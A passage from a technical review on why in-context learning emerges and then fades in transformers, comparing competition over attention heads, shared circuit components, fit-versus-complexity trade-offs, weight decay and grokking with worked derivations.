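Heads may also have attention to spare. Ruscio and colleagues report that in several language models, the token marking the start of the text receives 30–40% of attention, whatever the text is about. They argue that this token, called an attention sink, serves as a fixed reference point, so its share is not simply wasted. Even so, it's hard to claim that attention is always scarce when so much of it goes to a token with no content.

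The fixed total influences what heads learn. On a small synthetic task, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) replaced softmax attention with ReLU attention, which doesn't force the shares to sum to one. The network still learned the task, but no attention sink formed. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training tends to concentrate softmax shares on a few positions. If so, a head that starts divided between two jobs would tend to end up doing only one. Switching to ReLU attention in a network where ICL fades would directly test whether the fixed total contributes to the fading.

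### One network, two strategies

The most detailed evidence of a conflict comes from Singh and colleagues' 2025 network, which has two attention layers of eight heads each and nothing else between the input and the output. They trained it on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, with 20 drawings per class. One of the two labelled drawings in each input always shows the same character as the drawing to be labelled. They used four tests to separate the possible strategies:

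| Test | Change to the input | What ICL does | What CIWL does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | Labels become 0 and 1 | Answers correctly | Guesses |
| IWL | Matching character and right label both missing | Fails | Fails |
| CIWL | Right label present, but next to a different character | Guesses | Answers correctly |
| Flip | The two labels swap places | Gives the swapped label | Gives the label from training |

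The network can pass the IWL test only by pure recall, which it hardly learned. Even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, its accuracy on the test reached just 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for chance. ICL and CIWL were both present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and during that time CIWL took over control of the output from ICL.

The change took place in the first layer. While ICL was strong, some first-layer heads at each label's position attended to the drawing just before it, as an induction head requires. As ICL faded, these heads shifted their attention to the label itself. Most of the attention at these positions goes to either the drawing or the label, so strengthening one strategy within a head weakens the other.

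The second layer's function did not change. Its heads compare the drawing to be labeled with the information at each label's position, attend to the best match and copy that label to the output. With ICL, that information comes from the drawing in the input. Singh and colleagues believe that with CIWL it is a typical image of the label's character, which the first layer supplies from its weights, but they could not verify this directly.

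They tested this account by combining halves of the network from different points in training. When they gave each saved network the second layer and output weights from the end of training, the test results hardly changed, except for networks saved at the very start. The second layer that served CIWL at the end of training could therefore still perform ICL when paired with an earlier first layer. When they instead fixed the input embedding and first layer at a chosen point and let the second layer change as it normally would, the balance between the strategies stayed as it was at that point.

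These swaps are strong causal evidence that the first half of the network determines the strategy. But they moved the embedding together with the first-layer heads, so they don't separate the effects of the two. Attributing the strategy to the heads specifically therefore also depends on the attention patterns.

### How the slow mechanism helps the fast one

Because the two strategies share the second layer, training one can help the other. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that only ICL could solve, with labels that changed from one input to the next. Learning stalled for a long time, whereas ICL had appeared quickly on the original data, which also allowed CIWL. When they gave the new network the final second layer from the original run and kept it fixed, ICL formed quickly on the ICL-only data too.

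That second layer had already supported ICL once, which might explain why it worked. To rule this out, they trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve and used its second layer instead. Second layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run allowed ICL to form, while earlier and later ones did not. So a half-developed CIWL circuit contains parts that ICL can use, but a fully developed one is too specialised.

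The timing of the window casts doubt on the claim that CIWL's slow growth triggered ICL in the original run. ICL was already established in that run by about 3 million sequences, well before the window opened in the CIWL-only run, though the counts aren't strictly comparable because the data differed. It seems more likely that both strategies trained the second layer together from the beginning on the original data.

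A shared residual cannot explain the late failures. On ICL-only data, CIWL leaves the whole residual available, yet the late second layers still prevented ICL from forming. This is direct evidence of incompatible parts, but only for the second layer of a network that never learned ICL. In the original run, the second layer stayed compatible with ICL to the end.

Singh and colleagues also continued training the CIWL-only network on the original data, with all its weights free to change. ICL appeared and then faded if they started from an early point, but never appeared if CIWL had fully formed. This result doesn't distinguish between the views, because the second layer may have been too specialised, or CIWL may have left too little residual to train ICL.

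### The toy model

To capture these interactions, Singh and colleagues wrote a loss for four lists of numbers, or vectors. The first layer's contribution is $a$ for ICL and $d$ for CIWL, and both strategies use $b$ and $c$, which stand for the second layer. Stars mark the target values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu_1\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

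The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the table of all products of the vectors' entries, so a strategy works only if all three of its parts are right. Because the loss multiplies the two errors, either strategy can reduce the loss for both. In the simulations, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, which makes CIWL slower to learn.

The last term makes the strategies compete. The sum of squares of a product table is the product of the separate sums, so this term equals $\alpha\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert d\rVert^2$. By itself, it changes $a$ at the rate $-2\alpha\lVert d\rVert^2 a$, and therefore (own derivation)

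$$\frac{d\lVert a\rVert^2}{dt} = -4\alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

The same expression gives the rate for $\lVert d\rVert^2$. This is a Lotka–Volterra interaction. The simulations rescale each term by the size of its table, which changes only the constants. Singh and colleagues assumed this competition because the first layer seemed to be under pressure to serve one strategy or the other. They did not derive the competition term or the value of $\alpha$ from a measured shortage.

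The model separates two ingredients that are easy to confuse: $\alpha$ sets the strength of the conflict, and $\mu_1$ sets the preference for CIWL. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two squared errors, the upward push on $a$ is proportional to $E_2$, and the upward push on $d$ to $E_1 + \mu_1$ (own derivation). ICL is learned first, which brings $E_1$ close to zero. The outcome then depends on the constants:

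- With no preference ($\mu_1 = 0$), $d$ has almost no support left, and the conflict shrinks it to zero. ICL stays, as Singh and colleagues' simulations confirm.
- With a preference but no conflict ($\alpha = 0$), $d$ keeps growing. As $E_2$ falls, $a$ loses its support, but nothing pushes it down. ICL is outgrown (own derivation).
- With both at 0.1, as in the main simulation, $d$ grows slowly, $a$ loses its support, and the conflict then shrinks it to zero.

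The conflict plays the role that weight decay plays in the earlier models, except that it penalizes $a$ only while $d$ is strong. This may be relevant to the real network, because Singh and colleagues list no weight decay in their training set-up.

A slight preference isn't necessarily enough. If $b$ and $c$ stay at their targets and the mean squared entry of every target is 1, then for $\alpha = 0.1$ the fast strategy fades only if $\mu_1$ exceeds about 0.076 (own derivation). Below that value, the slow strategy gets stuck at roughly half strength or less. In the full model, training can weaken this barrier by enlarging $b$ and $c$ while shrinking $a$ and $d$, which preserves both strategies but reduces the conflict term.

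In the toy model, CIWL briefly got worse just as ICL was nearly complete, then resumed its growth. Singh and colleagues had not looked for this effect, but when they went back to the transformer's loss curves, they found a similar dip. They suspect that it comes from the conflict, but say that they do not fully understand it.

### Making in-context learning persist

The toy model suggests that ICL would last if it were as good as CIWL in the long run. ICL is at a disadvantage in the original task because it must match two different drawings of the same character, whereas CIWL matches a drawing with a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching drawing in the input identical to the one the network had to label. Each character still had 20 drawings, so CIWL's task was no easier.

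ICL then persisted after it emerged, and the Flip test showed that it still determined the output. The same change also worked in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, but the evidence was less conclusive because ICL had not completely faded in the comparison run either.

This is good evidence that preference matters, but it provides little evidence about conflict. The intervention changed only how well ICL fitted the data, not the heads or their budgets. The shared output could also explain the result, because it weakens only a mechanism that makes mistakes.

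Conflict also doesn't determine which strategy fades. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that ICL gave way to in-weights learning on handwritten characters, but in-weights learning gave way to ICL on a task of predicting points on sine curves. Two strategies that need the same part will conflict in either case, so the task or other training conditions must determine which one fades.

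### Was there a shortage of heads?

An experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that the competition did not arise simply because the first layer ran out of heads. They wanted to check whether ICL depended on a lucky starting point. In the original run, three of the eight first-layer heads did the previous-item step, and switching them off in the trained network abolished ICL. The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those three heads disabled throughout. ICL still appeared, only slightly later, and faded a little more slowly. If the first layer had been short of heads, removing three should have made the competition worse.

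The remaining five heads were evidently enough, and losing three did not make ICL fade faster. This counts against a simple shortage of heads as the cause of the fading. It also leaves open why, in the original run, three heads did not continue to perform ICL while the other five performed CIWL.

A network with only one attention layer learned CIWL just as well, so CIWL did not need the first layer. In the two-layer network, though, CIWL came to depend heavily on that layer. Removing the first layer's contribution to what the second-layer heads match against reduced accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to what those heads copy reduced accuracy to 59.3%. The conflict therefore depends on how the network came to implement CIWL during training, and it could have implemented CIWL differently.

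The clearest signs of crowding were in the second layer, where the strategies cooperate. Its eight heads have to store 12,800 pairings of character and label. Sharpening one head's attention improved results when that head was the only one active, but often worsened them when all eight were active. Singh and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that each head stores many overlapping pairings.

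Another control tests the effect of ICL on CIWL. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, ICL never formed, and CIWL developed on nearly the same schedule as before. In the toy model, blocking ICL should speed up CIWL about elevenfold once the shared parts are in place, because completing ICL cuts the push on CIWL from 1.1 to 0.1 with targets of the size assumed above (own derivation). Losing ICL's help in training the second layer might offset some of this speedup. Still, the interaction looks more one-sided in the transformer than in the toy model, with CIWL displacing ICL but ICL hardly delaying CIWL.

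The displacement is not always final, either. In a variant with MLPs and five drawings per character, ICL faded and later returned.

### Shared parts in other networks

Musat and colleagues found both cooperation and conflict among three versions of the same mechanism. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They varied two of the starting weights and mapped which version the network ended up with. The two versions that begin in layer 1 had a gradual boundary between them, but each had a sharp boundary with the version that uses layers 2 and 3.

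Musat and colleagues attribute the gradual boundary to cooperation between the two versions that begin in layer 1, which share that layer's head for the previous-item step and do their matching in different layers. By contrast, the version in layers 1 and 2 and the version in layers 2 and 3 both need layer 2, the first for matching and the second for the previous-item step. The map also showed an indirect effect, in which the version in layers 1 and 2 won only if a weight belonging to the version in layers 2 and 3 started large. Musat and colleagues suggest that this weight strengthened the version in layers 2 and 3, which held back the version in layers 1 and 3.

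All three versions add to the same output, so if they interacted only through the residual, there would be no obvious reason for some pairs to cooperate and others to conflict. This pattern supports the view that shared components matter. However, the experiment concerns which version forms, not whether an established one later fades.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports a fading network in which the layers' roles are the reverse of those in Singh and colleagues' study. Its generalising and memorising circuits both use the first layer to attend to the previous state, but they use the second layer differently. So there is no general rule about which layer the mechanisms compete for.

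In the same study, the second layer was forced to average, which made the matching circuit impossible. The network still went through the same generalising and memorising phases, as long as the internal signal had about 100 dimensions, enough to represent all the transition probabilities. An averaging circuit can evidently both generalise and memorise, and the network seems able to move between the two without any conflict over attention in that layer.

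In language models, a function may also move from one head to another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared changes in induction strength across all the heads of two Pythia models. In the model with 14 million parameters, the changes were small and mostly in the same direction. In the one with 160 million, some heads weakened considerably while others became stronger. If heads can compensate for each other in this way, a mechanism may survive losing one head to a competitor.

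### Fading without a contested head

ICL can also fade in networks where this conflict cannot occur. In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, each input position holds an item together with its label, so the network can match and copy in a single attention layer. It therefore has no previous-item step for another mechanism to displace, but ICL still faded under uneven weight decay.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same kind of fading in several tasks, including one where a one-layer transformer never forms induction heads. It argues that explanations based on these heads cannot cover such cases. A conflict over first-layer attention may cause the fading in Singh and colleagues' network, but fading does not require one.

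*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains fading without two competing circuits. On its account, training moves towards the memorising solution from the start. The network first learns a simplified version of that solution, which happens to behave much like the general one. The general behaviour then disappears as the network fills in the remaining detail. If this applies to a given network, it would be a mistake to look for a component that two mechanisms compete for, because the early and late behaviour come from one solution at different stages of completion.

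## Fourth view: training trades fit against complexity

A fourth explanation is that the better solution depends on how much data the network has seen. After few examples, a simple solution is the better choice. After many, a more complex solution's better fit outweighs its extra complexity. This shift accounts for the order of the two solutions without requiring them to compete for heads, norm or residual.

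### The crossover

Give each solution a total cost

$$F = nL + C$$

where $n$ is the number of examples so far, $L$ is the average loss per example and $C$ is a fixed cost for complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that computes the solution. A Bayesian learner gives each solution a probability proportional to $e^{-F}$, so the lowest total wins, and $e^{-C}$ is the weight a solution has before any data arrive.

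Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity cost of 100, and a complex one has a loss of 0.45 and a cost of 400. The totals are equal when the accumulated saving in loss has paid for the extra complexity:

$$n^* = \frac{400 - 100}{0.50 - 0.45} = 6{,}000$$

| Examples | Total, simple | Total, complex | Probability of the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 850 | nearly 100% |
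| 5,900 | 3,050 | 3,055 | 99.3% |
| 6,000 | 3,100 | 3,100 | 50% |
| 6,100 | 3,150 | 3,145 | 0.7% |
| 20,000 | 10,100 | 9,400 | nearly 0% |

The preference reverses within about 200 examples, although neither solution has changed. Differentiating the probabilities $P_i$ with respect to $n$ gives (own derivation)

$$\frac{dP_i}{dn} = P_i\,\big(\bar L - L_i\big)$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss, weighted by the current probabilities. This is Niiyama and colleagues' equation for the gambler, with low loss in place of high payout. Complexity sets the starting shares, and loss determines how they change. As in the gambler's case, the limited resource is probability.

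### Four algorithms for one task

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, observed a replacement of this kind. They trained a two-layer transformer on the same kind of ten-state random processes as in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. Four algorithms together described the network's predictions. Two use transition counts, one for inference and one for retrieval, and correspond to the generalising and memorising circuits in *Distinct mechanisms*. The other two use only counts of how often each state occurred.

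Retrieval predicts the training data better, but it needs a stored table of 100 probabilities for each training process and does badly on new processes. With 64 training processes, the network learned to infer from transition counts, but from about step 1,000 retrieval slowly displaced inference, and performance on new processes then got worse.

To follow the change, Park and colleagues described each saved network's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. They fitted the weights only on the training processes, but the same weights also reproduced the rise and fall in the networks' performance on new processes. This is good evidence that the average captures the network's behaviour.

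Better fit explains why retrieval eventually dominates, but not why inference comes first. One variation of the task suggests that simplicity affects the order. In the original task, the network often started with retrieval based on state counts, and counting transitions probably required a more complex attention head. When the researchers changed the input so that each symbol also encoded the latest transition, the phase based on state counts disappeared. With the new input, retrieval from transitions was both simpler and more accurate, so there was no tradeoff between simplicity and fit.

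### Complexity as an effective parameter count

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the trade-off to a regression task. Each input contains up to 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a list of eight numbers and $y$ is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The network must predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it. The weights come from a fixed set of $M$ lists, called tasks, which the researchers drew at random before training.

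The network's behaviour lies between that of two ideal predictors. Ridge regression estimates the weights from the pairs alone, so it works on any task. The memorising predictor averages the $M$ training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs. For any finite $M$, the memorising predictor has the lower expected loss on the training tasks, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

With up to about 8 tasks, the network went fairly directly to the memorising solution. With 16 to 128 tasks, it first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so its loss on new tasks fell and then rose. This reversal came later with more tasks, at step 2,570 for 16 tasks and step 14,700 for 128. With 362 or more, the network settled near ridge regression and stayed there for the rest of the 150,000 steps.

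For Bayesian learning in networks, a theorem gives the total cost as approximately

$$F = n\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

where $\ell$ is the loss at a solution and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count. Directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss do not add to it. The complexity cost now grows with the data, but more slowly than the loss term, so a better fit still wins eventually. For a loss gap of 0.05 and a $\lambda$ gap of 50, the crossover comes at about 9,100 examples (own calculation).

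Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by adding small random disturbances to a trained network's weights and measuring the average rise in loss. In networks that had memorised, $\lambda$ increased with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary ridge phase first appeared. The explanation requires both trends, but the test is only qualitative because the researchers did not use the estimates to predict when each network would switch. The estimates also levelled off above 32 tasks. The researchers had not expected this, and it may mean that the networks only partly reproduced the memorising predictor.

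This experiment used no weight decay, so fading does not always require a penalty on parameter norm, but the result doesn't show that complexity is the cause. The ideal memorising predictor is the best predictor of the training data under squared loss, so its errors are uncorrelated with anything else the network could compute from the same input. If the output were a weighted sum of the two predictors, minimising the loss would therefore give ridge regression a weight of zero (own derivation). The shared output could remove the ridge solution without a penalty on complexity, although this would not explain why that solution came first.

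The formula also doesn't explain why fading stops at 362 tasks, because it predicts an eventual switch for any finite number of tasks. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training, a late loss of flexibility, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but reach no firm conclusion. Too little training isn't an obvious explanation, since the networks closest to the boundary reached their lowest loss on new tasks between steps 25,000 and 30,000, long before training ended.

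### Three fitted constants

The quantitative version of this view comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. It covers three tasks: predicting the next ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours, linear regression, and a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task. In each, the researchers compared the network with a memorising predictor $M$, which knows all the training tasks, and a generalising predictor $G$, which knows only the distribution they came from. They modelled the log-odds in favour of memorising as

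$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training and $K$ is the complexity of a predictor. $K$ was estimated by compressing the predictor's code and stored data with four standard programs and taking the smallest result. The network's output should then be a mixture of $M$ and $G$, with $M$ given a share of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ and $G$ the rest.

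The losses and compressed sizes come from the ideal predictors, which leaves three constants to fit. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ account for a network learning less from its examples than an ideal Bayesian would. Without $\alpha$, the model memorises much too early. The constant $\beta$ scales the complexity penalty, which would otherwise be much too severe and make the switch too sharp. The worked example shows why a smaller penalty makes the switch more gradual. With a complexity gap of 6 instead of 300, the same change from 99.3% to 0.7% happens between 20 and 220 examples, an elevenfold increase in data instead of a 3% one (own calculation).

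The researchers fitted the constants on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the other 20% for testing. They repeated this for 72 versions of the three tasks, each with 11 training runs. In regression, the model accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the network's predictions. In classification, its predictions matched the network's 92% of the time, and for the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. Fitting a separate weight to every saved network, as Park and colleagues did, would often have required more than 900 constants per version instead of three.

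In three of the classification versions, the compressed sizes failed to reflect how easily the network memorised a few items, and the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit. The formula also applies only after an initial period of training, so it does not describe how the network learns the fast solution. At $N = 0$ it gives almost all the weight to the simpler predictor, which would mean that an untrained network already generalises.

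Predicting the time of the switch is a harder test. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time (own calculation). More tasks also narrow the loss gap, which delays the switch further. With enough tasks, the switch may take longer than any practical training run, which is a possible answer to the question Carroll and colleagues left open. In the urn task, the time did grow faster than the number of urns. But the last two switches, in runs of 2 million and 10 million steps, departed from the prediction, apparently because progress towards memorising slowed.

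In those runs, the learning rate decreased during training. With a constant rate, the networks often levelled off before they fully matched the memorising predictor, although the formula predicts a complete takeover. In regression, a decreasing rate fixed this after a 500-step warmup but not after a 5,000-step one. Neither fit nor complexity differs between those two schedules, so something about the optimiser must also matter.

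### Too complex, or just slow to learn?

The fitted penalty may partly measure learning speed. A network might be slow to memorise because it is biased against complex solutions, or because it needs many steps to build one. Either would delay the switch and could produce a larger fitted penalty (own inference).

The effect of network width illustrates the problem. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, transition-based inference appeared only with 1,024 processes or more, 16 times as many as before. They concluded that a wider network learns retrieval relatively faster. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also reports more memorisation in networks with wider MLPs, but attributes it to a weaker penalty, because the fitted $\beta$ fell as width increased. A program's compressed size does not depend on the network's width, so the fit could account for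 the effect only through $\beta$, whatever its cause.

Grokking poses a more basic problem for this view, because the network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one. If both fit the training data equally well, the loss gap is zero and the simpler solution has the lower total at every $n$. It should therefore lead from the start, with no memorising phase. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not cover this case, though terms it leaves out might. The meaning of $n$ is also less clear. Park and colleagues generated new sequences at every step, so the evidence accumulated, whereas a grokking network sees the same examples repeatedly. Explaining grokking therefore requires something more, such as a difference in learning speed together with a penalty on parameter norm.

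### Shares that must add up to one

The fitted weights cannot show whether the fast mechanism is outgrown or suppressed, because one weight can rise only if another falls. Park and colleagues required their weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. The two shares in the three-constant model, $\sigma$ and $1 - \sigma$, also sum to one by construction, and the averaging gate imposes the same trade-off.

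For example, suppose a fast mechanism has strength 4 and a slow one has strength 1, so the fast one's share is 80%. If the slow mechanism grows to 16, the fast one's share drops to 20% with its strength unchanged. If the fast mechanism instead shrinks to 1 while the slow one grows to 4, its share is again 20%.

The regression runs in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* show this ambiguity. With 256 or 512 tasks, the network's predictions moved closer to both ideal predictors during training, but approached the memorising one faster. The paper's relative measure therefore shifted towards memorisation even while the network was still getting closer to the generalising predictor. With 64 tasks, the distance to the generalising predictor first shrank and then grew, so the network's behaviour did move away from it. Even this doesn't show what happened to the mechanism inside, because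 both distances depend only on the output.

A defender of this view could reply that the distinction doesn't apply. In Carroll and colleagues' formula, the competitors are regions of parameter space, and each point in a region specifies all of the network's weights. When the network moves from the ridge region to the memorising one, one whole solution replaces another, so there need not be a separate ridge mechanism left that could be strong or weak.

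This reply is reasonable where the two solutions largely share the same weights. It is less convincing in general, because a network that memorises may still contain a working copy of the earlier mechanism. Weights that no longer affect the output add nothing to the local learning coefficient, so the coefficient gives little reason to erase that copy (own inference). In addition, Carroll and colleagues' runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two predictors, and an account of whole solutions doesn't specify what such networks contain.

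Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training processes' probabilities from MLP neurons after the network returned to retrieval, but not while it relied on inference. This preliminary evidence suggests that the network built the late mechanism's stored tables during the change, rather than starting to use tables it already had. It doesn't show whether the inference mechanism was still intact.

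### What gradient descent still has to do

A Bayesian learner compares all the solutions at once and reweights them as data arrive. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the network's current weights, so it cannot compare them with a distant solution. The training loss also does not include complexity unless a penalty for it is added. The three-constant model does not explain how training makes the trade-off, or how a network's solutions are weighted when it produces an output, as its developers acknowledge.

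The toy model by Singh and colleagues has separate terms for preference and conflict, and the fit–complexity account explains only the preference. It gives a reason why training would end at the better-fitting solution, but not what reduces the fast mechanism's weights along the way. Each of the other three views proposes a cause for that reduction, and these causes would produce different changes inside the network even if the output followed the same curve.

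## What happens when one resource is changed at a time

If two mechanisms compete for a resource, changing the supply of that resource should change how quickly the faster-learned one fades, or whether it fades at all. The four views involve different resources, so their predictions about weight decay, network size and training data differ. However, most of the available changes affect more than one resource.

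### Weight decay can protect the fast mechanism

In grokking, weight decay works against memorisation, which comes first and, on Varma and colleagues' account, is also the less efficient mechanism. Grokking alone therefore can't show which property matters. Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments on in-context learning separate the two.

The standard network was a 12-layer transformer that represents each position with 64 numbers, and an image encoder converts drawings into this form. It learned from 20 drawings of each of 1,600 characters in a collection called Omniglot. Training ran for up to 50 million steps and ended with perfect accuracy on the training sequences. There are about $10^{27}$ possible sequences and the network saw at most 1.6 billion, so it could hardly have memorised whole sequences, but it saw the same 32,000 drawings many times.

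ICL faded in this network without any weight decay, while the training loss was still falling. Singh and colleagues then added an L2 penalty, a penalty on the squared parameter norm, at several strengths. Stronger penalties made ICL decline more gradually, until it no longer declined during the runs and in-weights accuracy rose and fell instead. Above a strength of 0.0001, ICL faded again, and in-weights accuracy never rose above zero.

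ICL came first, but it faded without decay and survived with it, so decay does not simply remove whichever mechanism came first. The result fits the idea that decay removes the inefficient mechanism, if ICL needs less norm than recall. Singh and colleagues conclude that it does, but they infer this from the outcome. They did not measure the norm each strategy needs, whereas Varma and colleagues did so for grokking. The efficiency explanation is therefore plausible here but has no independent support.

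Efficiency alone also doesn't explain why the strength of the penalty mattered. In Varma and colleagues' theorem the strength cancels out, and it hardly affected when their networks lost the rule in ungrokking. But the theorem assumes that both mechanisms fit the data equally well. Suppose instead that recall fits slightly better and needs more norm. If $L$ is a strategy's loss and $N$ the norm it needs, recall has the lower total cost only when (own derivation)

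$$\alpha < \frac{2\,(L_{\text{ICL}} - L_{\text{IWL}})}{N_{\text{IWL}}^2 - N_{\text{ICL}}^2}$$

For example, if ICL has a loss 0.01 higher and a squared norm 1,000 lower, the threshold is 0.00002. ICL fades if weight decay is weaker than this, because its higher loss outweighs its lower norm, and stays if decay is stronger. At some even higher strength, neither strategy may reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty on its norm, which would explain why ICL faded again with no recall to replace it.

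Singh and colleagues suggest that the fit differs because softmax attention always gives some weight to the wrong examples. If the three matching drawings each score 5 higher than the other five, 1.1% of the attention still goes to the other drawings' labels (own calculation). Recall doesn't depend on this match. The later finding that ICL persisted when the matching drawing was an exact copy is consistent with this explanation.

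Two details of the method limit these conclusions. The in-weights test leaves the right label out of the input, so it can't detect CIWL, the hybrid that needs the label to be present. In 2023 the group saw networks score better when the label was available, so only pure recall may have receded under the penalty. The penalty was also part of the loss, so the optimiser, Adam, divided its gradient, like the rest of each parameter's gradient, by that parameter's recent typical gradient size. Parameters with large gradients therefore shrank less than the penalty's nominal strength suggests (own inference).

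### Decay on some layers only

Singh and colleagues also applied decay to one group of layers at a time. ICL still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers, but it faded much less when they applied it only to the MLP layers or only to the image encoder. Earlier research had found that MLP layers store learned associations, so Singh and colleagues interpreted these results as decay holding back recall.

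In Nguyen and Reddy's network, heavier weight decay on the attention head made ICL fade sooner. Together, the two experiments suggest that weight decay harms whichever mechanism depends on the layers it penalises.

However, neither experiment shows that the two mechanisms compete through norm. Decay on the MLP layers raises the penalty on recall, but it also keeps recall weak, which leaves more residual to sustain ICL and reduces the use of any shared components. ICL should therefore last longer whether the mechanisms compete through norm, the output or shared components. A better test would change how much norm recall needs while keeping its contribution to the output the same.

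### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' million-step run showed that a network can grok without weight decay, but many networks fail to. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of these failures to rounding errors.

Computers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Adding anything much smaller than $10^{-7}$ to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the right answer's logit is far enough ahead, the other terms in the softmax sum are lost to rounding, and the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1. The loss and the gradient on that logit are then exactly zero, so nothing pushes the logit up any further. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In exact arithmetic, the residual would never reach zero.

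They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. Using 64-bit numbers in the softmax delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further. When they trained on only 40% of the possible sums, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. This explains why regularisation seems essential on small datasets, where researchers usually study grokking.

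To avoid the collapse, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1 - x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With this replacement, called StableMax, the network trained on the same 40% of sums grokked without weight decay, and its weight norm increased substantially. In the runs with weight decay in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, the norm had typically fallen to 0.42 times its value at memorisation by the time the network grokked.

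But StableMax also changes the loss. With two answers and logits of 10 and −10, the wrong answer has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ under softmax and 0.8% under StableMax (own calculation). StableMax therefore leaves a slow mechanism far more residual to learn from, even before rounding matters.

In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (October 2026), Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen ran a cleaner test. They rewrote the calculation so that rounding no longer deletes the gradient, but left the loss unchanged. They trained two-layer networks to compute $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97 without decay. With the standard calculation, test accuracy reached 61%, then fell to 23% when the right answer's lead passed about 16.6, the limit for 32-bit numbers. With the corrected calculation, accuracy followed the same course up to that point and then rose to 85%.

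So rounding does interrupt generalisation, and a network can generalise well beyond that point without decay. Decay may still help, since the corrected networks reached 100% on the same task when Barron and colleagues used decay. But those runs also used a different optimiser setting, so decay alone may not explain the gap between 85% and 100%.

The standard calculation does more damage than just stopping the learning. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its size, and that average shrinks while the gradients are missing. When some of the gradients return, Adam divides them by a number that is far too small and takes an oversized step.

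The same rescaling weakens the coupling through the shared residual. If a fast mechanism reduces the residual a thousandfold, plain gradient descent takes steps a thousand times smaller for the slow one. Adam divides each step by a running average of gradient size, which soon shrinks by about the same factor, so its steps stay about the same size until the gradients approach $\epsilon$, a tiny constant added to the divisor. A shared residual should therefore slow the second mechanism's learning much less under Adam than the competition equations suggest (own inference).

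### What takes the place of decay

After memorisation, a network can keep lowering the loss by multiplying all its logits by the same factor, which doesn't change any of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that updates at this stage pointed largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers, where 1 means exact alignment. They argue that weight decay induces grokking mainly by opposing this scaling.

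They tested this with an optimiser called ⊥Grad, which removes the part of the gradient that lies along the current parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\nabla\mathcal{L} - \frac{\theta_t\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}}{\theta_t\cdot\theta_t}\,\theta_t\right)$$

Networks trained this way generalised without first memorising the training data. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps.

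⊥Grad has no decay setting but in effect still applies decay. When larger parameters would lower the loss, $\theta\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is negative, and the extra term pulls every parameter towards zero just enough to cancel the growth (own derivation). The total norm therefore stays almost constant, and one mechanism can gain norm only if others lose it. The experiment supports the claim that growing logits delay generalisation, but it doesn't remove competition for norm.

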